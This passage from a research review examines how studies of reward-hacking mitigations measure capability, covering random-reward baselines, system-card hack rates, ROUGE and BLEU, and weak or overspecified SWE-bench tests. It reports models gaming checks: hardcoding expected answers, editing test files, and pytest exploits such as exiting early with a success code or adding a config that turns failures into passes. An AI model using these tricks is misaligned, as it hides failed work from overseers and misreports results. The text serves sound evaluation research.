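These results mostly affect comparisons with the before-training arm. Suppose a mitigated model scores 20 points higher than it did before training. If the benchmark is contaminated or requires a strict answer format, training with a random reward might have produced the same gain, so the gain is poor evidence that the mitigation left real learning intact. The no-loophole arm is a better baseline because it has had the same opportunity to recall answers and learn the format. A random-reward arm would measure the effect directly but would require another set of training runs.

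This concern is especially relevant to mitigation studies because all four experimental reward hacking studies discussed above use Qwen models for at least some of their results. Public LeetCode problems are as likely to be in the training data as MATH-500 is. In the studies by Wong and colleagues and by Wu and Tang, code also earns part of the reward just for compiling, so the models learn something about format. Countdown is safer because researchers can generate new problems. For ordinary programming tasks, the nearest equivalent is to use problems published after the model's training data ends.

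### Hack rates in system cards

AI companies publish hack rates and capability scores together in the system card for a new model. These figures don't show how a mitigation trades capability for less hacking, because the system cards don't compare versions of the model with and without the mitigation.

*Reward Hacking*, a web page of notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists figures from tests that are separate from the training environments. On impossible coding problems, the model hacked 37.5% of the time, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. The older Claude Opus 4.6 had rates of 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve using a computer's graphical interface, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of the time with a neutral prompt and 3.8% with the discouraging one. Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the discouraging prompt (31.6%) than with the neutral one (24.0%).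 Tests with only one prompt would not have shown that the two models' hack rates moved in opposite directions on these tasks.

A buyer choosing between the two models can use these numbers as they are. They are not enough to work out how much capability was lost by reducing the hack rate, because the models come from different training runs and presumably differ in many ways besides any mitigation. Mythos Preview may hack less because Anthropic did something to discourage it, or because a more capable model is better at recognising that a task is impossible. A high capability score and a lower hack rate are consistent with a mitigation that did not reduce capability, and also with one that reduced it substantially while other improvements more than made up for the loss.

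A hack that passes as a solution can raise a model's capability score, making the model look more capable than it is. It therefore makes sense that Anthropic's Mythos Preview card includes a note on reward hacking among the task-based evaluations of the model's autonomy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a matched pair of configurations of one model, in which Fable has additional safeguards for high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Comparing their scores on ordinary tasks would isolate the safeguards' effect on performance far better than comparing successive models. A company could likewise test whether its measures against reward hacking preserve capability by comparing two training runs that differ only in those measures.

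## Using word-overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU

Word-overlap scores count the words and phrases that a model's answer shares with a reference answer, usually one written by a person. Researchers use them as utility metrics for summarisation and question answering, where many datasets include reference answers and no program can check whether a response is right. The scores take little compute, are repeatable, and allow comparison with years of published work. They are also used in mitigation research; Adversarial Reward Auditing, for example, reports ROUGE-L. Flattery and persuasion, which might sway a language-model judge, don't work on a formula. But models have learned to exploit these formulas in other ways, and a change in answer length can raise or lower the score depending on which variant the researcher picked.

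### How BLEU and ROUGE-L work

BLEU comes from machine translation. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision p_n is the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching word doesn't help. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, give the formula as

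BLEU = BP · exp(Σ w_n log p_n)

The weights w_n are usually equal, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. Precision alone would favour very short answers, so the brevity penalty BP lowers the score of an answer that is shorter than the reference. For an answer of c words and a reference of r words, BP is 1 if c > r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise.

ROUGE is a family of scores for summarisation. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words and ROUGE-2 shared word pairs. ROUGE-L, as Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, explain, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with other words allowed in between. If the reference has m words and the answer has n, then

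recall = LCS/m, precision = LCS/n, F1 = 2·LCS/(m + n).

Papers often multiply these scores by 100.

Suppose the reference is "The council approved the new bridge on Monday". Here are the scores of two possible answers:

| Answer | LCS | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Monday the council approved a bridge | 4 | 0.53 | 0 |
| The council rejected the new bridge on Monday | 7 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

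The first answer is right and the second is wrong, but the second scores much higher on both metrics. The first gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and BLEU uses a geometric mean, which is zero if any of its terms is zero. Many implementations use smoothing to avoid these zeros, which is one reason two programs can give different BLEU scores for the same text. An overlap metric is useful only to the extent that right answers outscore wrong ones on average, but changing one word in a long sentence can make an answer wrong while barely lowering its score.

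### How length changes the score

Take a reference of 50 words and three summaries of different lengths:

| Summary length | LCS | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 10 | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 50 words | 12 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| 100 words | 16 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.213 |

The longest summary matches the most content but has the lowest F1, while the shortest matches the least and has the highest F1. If a mitigation cuts the average summary from 50 words to 30, a paper that reports F1 will show a slight gain, and one that reports recall will show a drop of one sixth.

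When an answer grows by k words and its LCS grows by j, recall rises if j is above zero and never falls. Precision rises only if j/k is greater than the current precision, and F1 rises only if j/k is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.24, at least 12% of the added words have to match for the score not to fall. Going from 50 to 100 words adds 4 matches in 50 words, or 8%, so F1 drops. Going from 50 to 30 words removes 2 matches in 20 words, or 10%, so F1 rises because the removed words matched at a rate below 12%. F1 scores on real summaries are often low, so an answer can be padded or cut quite a lot without lowering its score.

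BLEU multiplies the 30-word summary's score by a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 50/30), or 0.51, so the summary's n-gram precisions would have to nearly double to make up for its length. The 100-word summary gets no brevity penalty, so only lower precision reduces its score. A mitigation that makes answers shorter than the references will therefore tend to look harmful on BLEU and ROUGE recall, but may look harmless or even helpful on ROUGE F1.

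These effects show up in real data. Liu and colleagues split 100 replies to Twitter conversations into two groups, according to whether their length differed from the reference reply's by more or less than six words. The average BLEU-1 score, which uses single words only, was 0.172 for the replies closer in length and 0.101 for the others. Human ratings of the two groups were almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57.

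### What happened when models optimised these scores

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups optimised overlap scores directly, and their results show unusually clearly how these scores fail. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. One version learned to predict the words of the reference summaries. A second started the same way, then used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third combined the two objectives. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the article's important parts.

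Two years later, *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) repeated the experiment with a stronger starting model and also tried a reward that combined ROUGE-L with a question-answering score. For that score, the researchers blanked out names in sentences from each article and had a question-answering program look for the missing names in the summary. Three people rated summaries of 50 articles.

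| Study | Training | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Word prediction | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| | ROUGE-L reward | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| | Both objectives | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |
| Scialom and colleagues | Word prediction | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| | ROUGE-L reward added | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| | ROUGE-L and question-answering reward added | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

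In both studies the model with the best ROUGE-L wrote the least readable summaries. One summary by the model that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone began sensibly, then wrongly credited the racing driver Jenson Button with another driver's results and trailed off into fragments such as "In 11 races" and "And". It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the word-prediction model's summary of the same article. Stray words in roughly the right order can lengthen the common subsequence even if they don't form a sentence. Using ROUGE-2 as the reward led to a different exploit, in which summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

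The first three rows can also be read as a small mitigation study, with the ROUGE-only model as the unmitigated arm and the addition of word prediction to the objective as the mitigation. If ROUGE-L were the utility metric, the mitigation would appear to reduce utility by 2.2 points. But human raters scored the mitigated model nearly three points higher out of ten on readability and more than one point higher on relevance.

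A second overlap score is an unreliable safeguard. In the experiment by Scialom and colleagues, ROUGE-2 fell from 17.78 to 16.30 under the ROUGE-L reward, which might have alerted a careful reader. In the earlier experiment, ROUGE-2 rose from 14.81 to 15.75 while readability fell sharply. The question-answering scores fell by a few points at most when ROUGE-L was the only reward, too little to suggest that readability had dropped from 7.07 to 2.14.

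*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that the damage comes from the metric rather than from unstable reinforcement learning, because the researchers optimised ROUGE without any training. They used best-of-N sampling, in which they drew up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post from a fixed model, kept the one with the highest score, and asked people to compare it with the reference. Quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model trained on human preferences. With still more selection by ROUGE, quality declined. Every candidate came from a model that wrote ordinary summaries, so choosing among them by ROUGE was enough to cause the decline.

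Another result from the same study is even more relevant to comparing two arms. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate references, the figure was 43%. Yet on these Reddit posts, the feedback-trained models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the imitation-trained ones. ROUGE matched the human choice about 57% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the feedback-trained model.

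#### Recall as a reward in 2026

Modern systems can use the same arithmetic without counting words. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare two responses, write a critique of each and name the better one. Rewarding only the final choice encourages lucky guesses, so they also rewarded critiques that resembled those of human annotators. A separate language model extracted the points from each critique and measured how well they matched the annotators' points.

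Before training, the researchers tested several versions of this similarity score on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand as correct or incorrect. With the strongest scoring model, recall over all the human's points was the most accurate, at 94% (46 of 49). F1 and recall over only the core points tied for second, at 92% (45 of 49).

Under the recall reward, the model learned to write an excessive number of critiques. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell, as one would expect from a score that extra points can't lower. The researchers switched to F1 over the core points, which worked for longer. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became very long while its choices got worse. The researchers fixed this by telling the scoring model to check for repetition first. BLEU's formula addresses the same exploit by capping the credit for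 repeated n-grams, whereas a language model computing F1 apparently needed an instruction.

A metric's accuracy on a fixed set of ordinary responses is thus weak evidence of its accuracy on responses from a model trained against it.

### When overlap does track quality

Overlap scores do have some value. The best evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who took 889 pairs of chatbot responses for which users had recorded a preference and checked how often BLEU scored the preferred response higher. With five reference answers, all written by strong language models, it did so 74.2% of the time. The figures were 76.7% and 77.6% for two specialised reward models (the paper's introduction gives the second as 75.6%), and 65.1% for always choosing the longer response.

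Reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four instruction-following benchmarks from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 after training on a reward model. Random rewards gave only 35.3, so this differs from other cases in which Qwen models improved whatever the reward. The BLEU-trained model beat the one trained on a reward model on two of three factuality tests and matched it on the third.

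Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Language-model judges scored all four benchmarks, and the two people who compared outputs by hand were co-authors, though they hadn't seen the outputs before. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases, counting ties in its favour. Fine-tuning on the reference answers also did about as well as training with BLEU. It gave 45.8 for Qwen2.5-7B with the same number of steps, and for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B it beat BLEU by 37.7 to 33.8. BLEU seems to have worked mainly by pulling the model towards good reference answers.

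That would explain why the references matter so much. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time. With one from a very small Qwen model, agreement was 60.9%, worse than always choosing the longer response. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement was only 69.5%. Across reference models, the correlation between agreement and the mismatch in length was −0.78. In a smaller training run, references from Gemini left the benchmark average almost unchanged at 34.6, while the dataset's own references raised it to 45.3. Gemini's references averaged around 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model being trained could write at most 512, so the brevity penalty probably contributed to the poor result.

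How well overlap scores work also depends on the task. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look quite different. Overlap scores also work poorly for conversation, because many sensible replies to the same message, such as a suggestion to go to a movie, can have no words in common. Liu and colleagues found that ROUGE had no reliable correlation with human ratings of Twitter replies, and that no overlap score had one on technical support chats.

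Chang and colleagues credit BLEU's success as a reward, where ROUGE-L had failed, to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. BLEU's formula may also have helped, because it mostly rewards matching runs of several words, which sentence fragments rarely contain. Training may also have been too short, at 1,250 steps, for quality to decline, since Stiennon and colleagues saw quality rise under light optimisation of ROUGE before it fell.

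The 74% agreement doesn't carry over directly to a mitigation study. Those pairs came from different chatbots, and the analysis left out ties, so many of the differences in quality were probably large. Outputs from two arms that start from the same model are more like the pairs on which ROUGE agreed with people 50% to 57% of the time. Overlap is most credible as a utility metric when neither arm was trained on a similar metric, the references are good and about as long as the answers, and the possible loss of quality is large enough to change which facts an answer contains.

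### Checks before relying on an overlap score

A paper should state which ROUGE variant it used (ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 or ROUGE-L), whether it reports recall, precision or F1, and, for BLEU, the smoothing and word-splitting rules. Otherwise, a one-point drop in ROUGE is hard to interpret. The paper should also give the average length of each arm's answers and of the references, so that readers can apply the break-even rule. The arms need the same sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Stiennon and colleagues found that temperature often had a significant effect on ROUGE, and that it mattered more than model size for their imitation-trained models.

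Researchers can control for length by matching or by regression. Paulus and colleagues matched lengths in one comparison on New York Times articles by cutting every summary to the length of its reference and then reporting recall. Stiennon and colleagues used regression. They fitted a model that predicts which of two summaries people prefer from the identity of the two systems and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set that logarithm to zero to estimate the preference at equal length. This lowered their best model's win rate against the references by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. The equivalent for an overlap score is

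score = α + δ · mitigated + γ · log(n/m)

where "mitigated" is 1 for the mitigated arm and 0 for the other, and δ is the difference between the arms at equal length. Because F1 and BLEU usually peak at some intermediate length, a straight line may fit badly, and comparing the arms within bands of similar length is a sensible alternative. Neither method works well if the two arms' lengths hardly overlap. The unadjusted difference still belongs in the paper, since a summary that has become too short to cover the article really is worse.

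Using several references reduces the penalty for valid rewording, but someone should read a sample of the references. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on the CNN and Daily Mail data, people rated the first three sentences of the article above the reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The copied sentences were longer, but the researchers estimated that they would still have scored 5.68 at the references' length. They also read the 20 cases, out of 143, in which the copied sentences won by the widest margins. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A mitigation that stops a model from inventing details could reduce the model's overlap with references like these.

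Copying an article's first three sentences is also a useful baseline. On the same news data, Paulus and colleagues cite a ROUGE-L of 35.5 for this method, and their word-prediction model scored 35.49. Because copying scores about as well as a trained summariser, an unchanged score is very weak evidence that a model can still summarise. Reddit posts are a better test, since people rate copied text poorly there.

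Shuffled text is a second baseline. ROUGE-1 ignores word order by definition, and Stiennon and colleagues report that ROUGE in general is largely insensitive to shuffling a summary's sentences. A researcher can shuffle the text within each answer from one arm and rescore the answers. If the score drops only slightly, the metric could not have detected a loss of coherence in the other arm.

Finally, an overlap score needs to be paired with a measure of whether the content is true, because replacing "approved" with "rejected" reverses the meaning but changes only one word. One option is the question-answering score. On the human ratings from the 2017 experiment, its best version had a rank correlation of 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-L. Those ratings included summaries from the model trained on ROUGE-L, which probably made ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary summaries.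 Another option is to measure entailment, meaning whether one text follows logically from another. In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018), Pasunuru and Bansal added an entailment reward to a ROUGE reward and got better ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores than with ROUGE alone, so rewarding entailment need not reduce overlap.

Some recent projects don't use n-grams. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo et al., 2026) trains models to write peer reviews and compares those reviews with expert ones using a reranker, a model that scores how closely two texts are related in meaning. This should handle rewording better than BLEU, but it isn't necessarily harder to exploit. The critique-writing models were also trained against a similarity score based on meaning, and they learned to inflate it.

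## Using unit tests to measure coding ability

Unit tests run a program and check what it does, so two correct programs can both pass even if they share hardly any lines. This avoids the main weakness of overlap scores. The pass rate is therefore the usual utility metric for coding models, and most of the coding studies discussed above report one. It measures ability only to the extent that the tests accept correct code and reject wrong code, and that the model cannot access them.

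### How a test suite grades code

A program called a test harness runs the tests and records the results. For a short exercise, a solution usually counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Changes to existing software need two sets of tests. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, collects resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), one set of tests fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the other passes both before and after the fix and checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. Most of the evidence below comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset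 of 500 tasks that human experts screened in 2024, and from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks.

The standard summary is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes all the tests. If a model makes n_i attempts at problem i and c_i of them pass, then over N problems

pass@1 = (1/N) · Σ c_i / n_i.

With one attempt per problem, the average pass rate is the share of problems that pass. Pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts passes. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both over four runs. A problem that passes in one run out of four counts as 0.25 in the average and 1 in pass@4, so a mitigation could make a model much less reliable without changing its pass@4. Extra attempts also give wrong code more chances to pass. If each wrong attempt at a problem has a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false pass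 in four independent wrong attempts is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The harness can introduce errors of its own. SWE-bench reads test results from a text log. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that SWE-bench's log reader often failed on entries spanning two lines. In one task, it recorded "Regression for #9362", part of a test's description, as the name of a test. After correcting the reader, they found 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing.

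### Tests that accept wrong code

One task from seaborn, a Python plotting library, is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. A coding agent from IBM wrote a patch that deletes the missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the project's test, which uses data with gaps in both x and y. But when only x has a gap, the patched function stops with an error. Worse, if x and y had the same number of gaps but in different rows, the lists would have equal lengths and the function would fit a curve to mismatched points.

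UTBoost, the tool that exposed this patch, uses a language model to write extra tests and looks for patches that behave differently from the human developers' fix (the reference patch). Two of the researchers then checked each discrepancy by hand. They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests across SWE-bench Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite. These insufficient tests and the errors in the log reader had led the benchmark to pass 345 wrong patches.

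*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later tool from an overlapping team, searches much more thoroughly. It first generates tests for lines of code that the reference patch affects and the existing tests don't reach. A language model then writes mutants, which are slightly altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the existing tests. Three models vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference patch. The tool writes new tests to reject any wrong mutants that pass, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one.

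The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes.

The 19.78% figure depends on which requirements are considered fair. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before passing it on, which causes an error only if the password is a number. A developer might call that a bug or consider the test unreasonable. The figure also depends on how thoroughly the patches are tested, since UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches.

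OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports lower figures for weak tests on SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, while a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks in the agent review and 9.4% in the engineers' review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken overall and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

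These percentages are hard to reconcile with SWE-ABS, whose strengthened tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. The discrepancy probably arises partly because OpenAI's reviewers looked only at tasks the filter had flagged, and the filter may miss tasks that many models pass with subtly wrong code. SWE-ABS also counts a test suite as weak if even one passing patch is wrong.

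METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used human judgement instead of more tests. In a March 2026 study, it asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed patches) as they would in real life, without telling them who or what wrote each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for this baseline, the share of the models' patches that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

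False passes make up only part of that gap. Only patches that failed to fix the issue or broke something else count as false passes here. Maintainers rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which doesn't make it wrong. METR also notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review.

### Why a weak suite can favour either arm

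False passes can reverse the result of a comparison if one arm has a higher rate of them than the other. They would do limited harm if the rates were equal. In SWE-ABS, the top agent on SWE-bench Verified scored 78.8% with the original tests and 62.2% with the strengthened ones, while the runner-up went from 77.4% to 65.4%. If the strengthened tests are right, the first agent's lead of 1.4 points was really a deficit of 3.2. The share of wrong responses that the original tests accepted (f in the error model) was 16.6/37.8, or 0.44, for the first agent and 12.0/34.6, or 0.35, for the second.

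How a system uses tests seems to affect how often its wrong patches pass. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) compares two systems running the same pair of language models. SWE-agent lets the model decide what to do next, while Agentless follows a fixed workflow. The patch passed a test the system had written itself but failed the real tests in 17–26% of SWE-agent's patched tasks and 4–5% of Agentless's.

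Working towards a visible test can also raise the share of false passes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a patch and a test for each of 449 issues. Of the 229 patches that passed their generated test, 50 (21.8%) failed the benchmark's hidden tests. The model then revised the other 220 cases with the test in view. Another 22 patches now passed, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests, which raised the share of false passes to 25.5% overall. Revision gained 22 tasks by the generated tests but only five by the hidden tests, partly because two revisions broke patches that had been correct.

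That experiment did not change any weights, but reinforcement learning on test results applies the same pressure for hundreds of steps. An unmitigated model may learn to write special cases for likely test inputs, and a weak test suite will then bias the comparison in its favour.

The error can also favour the mitigated arm. If a monitor penalises blatant tampering but not shallow guesswork, training may push the model towards programs that handle common inputs and guess the rest, and a weak test suite accepts many of these programs. METR's results show a similar pattern between ordinary model releases. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose sharply, but so did the number of passing patches that maintainers rejected because they didn't work properly.

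### Tests that reject correct code

Many benchmark tests were written to check the change that originally fixed the issue, so they can require details that aren't in the issue. One SWE-bench task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. In another task, from the algebra library SymPy, the issue describes one bug, but the tests also cover two others that the original developers fixed at the same time.

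OpenAI found these examples when it audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. Serious faults appeared in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that required implementation details (35.5%) or features (18.8%) that the task did not state. OpenAI chose these tasks because a strong model often failed them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks are still about 16% of the benchmark's 500.

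Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched whole benchmarks for overspecified tests, which reject some reasonable fixes. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and judged whether every reasonable fix would pass. The models flagged 89% of tasks that human audits had identified as overspecified and 4% of tasks known to be fine. On that basis, 23% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-Bench Pro are overspecified. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 88% of the rest.

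To check whether the failing patches were any good, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix, and 61% passed. But more patches will pass weaker tests whether or not the original tests were unfair. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed, and many of those they inspected missed a related case. They treat 61% as an upper bound.

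METR's maintainers found far fewer false rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues covered. A sample of 27 issues is compatible with a true share as high as 18%. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of human patches that had already been merged, so they turn down some code that works.

False rejections are especially misleading in studies of reward hacking, because a test that rejects correct answers gives the model an incentive to hack. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a reward hacking benchmark built from 154 hard programming-contest problems. In nine of these, which the paper calls ambiguous, the checker rejects valid answers or the test data is wrong. One problem has many valid answers for the input 1, but the checker accepts only the pair (20250126, 1). OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5, hardcoded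 expected answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems and on one of the other 145. A mitigation that stops this behaviour will lower the pass rate on visible tests without reducing the number of problems the model actually solves.

Correcting the checker can change a comparison considerably. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, ran eight models on nine ambiguous problems and wrote new validators that accept any answer the problem statement allows. GPT-5.3 Codex and Grok 4.5 both scored 35.6% under the original checker with confirmed hacks removed, but 53.9% and 65.0%, respectively, under the new validators. The correction raised scores by 10.6 to 29.4 points across the eight models, so a checker fault can distort comparisons even when it is identical for every model.

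### Tests that the model can read, edit or remember

A model that can read the tests can copy the expected outputs into its program. In Gomez's experiments, this was the most common hack in the submitted code.

Write-protecting the test files stops a model from rewriting them, as the Countdown models did, but this isn't enough if the model's code runs inside the program that keeps the score. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, study three exploits of pytest, the usual Python testing tool:

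- The submission quits the test run early with the code that signals success.
- It returns an object that compares as equal to anything, so every check on its value succeeds.
- It adds a configuration file, which pytest loads automatically, that changes reported failures into passes.

Four open-weight models were trained on difficult programming problems with a reward based on whether pytest reported a pass. When the training prompt described exploits, the models' pass rate rose under pytest but stayed near zero under a stricter evaluator.

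It is harder to stop a model from using solutions it remembers from training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem statement for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require an edit_only parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Tests that require such details therefore measure recall as well as skill. Two arms that start from the same base model have seen the same material, but one may reproduce it more readily after training. If a mitigation makes the model less likely to reproduce remembered code, the model's pass rate may drop on these tasks even though it programs as well as before.

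### Separating hacks from wrong answers

A model can hack whether or not its code is correct, and studies differ in which combinations of the two they count as reward hacking. Gomez considers only what the model did, so editing a test file is a hack even if the submitted program is correct. Hu and colleagues count a response as a hack only if its code contains one of the exploits they know about, passes the leaky pytest evaluator, and fails the strict one. The table shows how each rule treats an exploit it covers.

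| | Code is correct | Code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No hack | Genuine solution | Honest failure, or a false pass if the tests are weak |
| Hack | A hack for Gomez, but not for Hu and colleagues | A hack for both if it passes; only for Gomez if it fails |

Hu and colleagues combine several conditions because each is unreliable alone. An exploit in the code may never run, or may be unnecessary because the program already works. A submission can also fail the strict evaluator for unrelated reasons. Their rule gives good evidence that an exploit caused a pass, but it misses hacks that aren't on the list, such as hardcoded answers.

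Many runs that hack the tests can still produce a correct program. Gomez tested a mitigation that combined a policy against hacking with a tool for reporting faulty tests. Across that condition and three others, models edited test files in 95 runs. The final program was correct in 70 of these, and wrong but recorded as passing in 10. The other 15 were wrong and failed, or were impossible to judge. The combined mitigation cut the hack rate from 23.6% to 5.3%. If edits that accompanied a correct program were not counted as hacks, the rates would be about 15.3% and 3.6%. The relative reduction is nearly the same here, but the two ways of counting would give very different results if a mitigation mainly changed correct runs.

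The act-based rule has an advantage in a tradeoff study because it keeps the hack rate separate from utility. Suppose that 40 of 100 responses in each arm contain an exploit that secures a pass, and that the underlying program is correct in 10 of those 40 cases in one arm and 25 in the other. The act-based hack rate is 40% in both arms. If an exploit counted as a hack only when the program also failed the strict evaluator, the rates would be 30% and 15%, and the second model would appear to hack half as often when it is only better at programming. Utility should depend only on whether the program is correct. Gomez credits a correct program even if the run also counts as a hack.

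### Held-out tests, judges and file-edit detection

Researchers need a way to tell which cell each response belongs in. Gabor and colleagues compared three automatic methods on their benchmark. They gave Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI a folder with the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them, and let the agents edit everything. The first method used held-out tests, which made up as much as 30% of each problem's test cases. The second had language-model judges read the final program, and the third recorded any change to the test files. The researchers then reviewed the flagged cases by hand.

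Held-out tests were a rough guide to hacking. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were hacks, three were heuristics (programs that work on many inputs without solving the general problem), and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an edge case. Three other heuristic programs, all from Claude Code, passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the test inputs lacked variety. Some attempts to hardcode answers failed even the visible tests, so a filter applied only to passing submissions would miss them.

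The GPT-5 judge did better on the unambiguous problems, with one false alarm and no known misses. When a submission failed only held-out tests and GPT-5 classified it as legitimate, that classification was always correct. The researchers concluded that held-out tests added very little to a judge in clear cases. File-edit detection found that one agent, Gemini, had changed the test script before its final test run, although its solution was correct. It also found five cases in which Gemini deleted the test files after passing, which the researchers considered undesirable but not a hack.

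This evidence is limited because the set used to compare judges contained only 12 true hacks, and people did not systematically review submissions that every method had cleared. Contest programs are also short, and judges have done worse on larger codebases. A judge given only the final program cannot detect that the model edited the tests along the way, so file-edit detection is worth keeping even if it rarely finds anything.

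Held-out tests are more useful for measuring ability than for detecting hacks. On the 145 unambiguous problems, Claude Code passed the visible tests 48% of the time and all the tests 44% of the time, while 42% of its submissions were legitimate and correct. Adding the held-out tests therefore removed about two thirds of the excess of the pass rate over the rate of legitimate, correct submissions. For Codex, the three figures were 79%, 77% and 77%. The gap between the two agents was 30 points on visible tests alone and 35 points on legitimate, correct submissions.

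### Repairing a test suite and the limits of each repair

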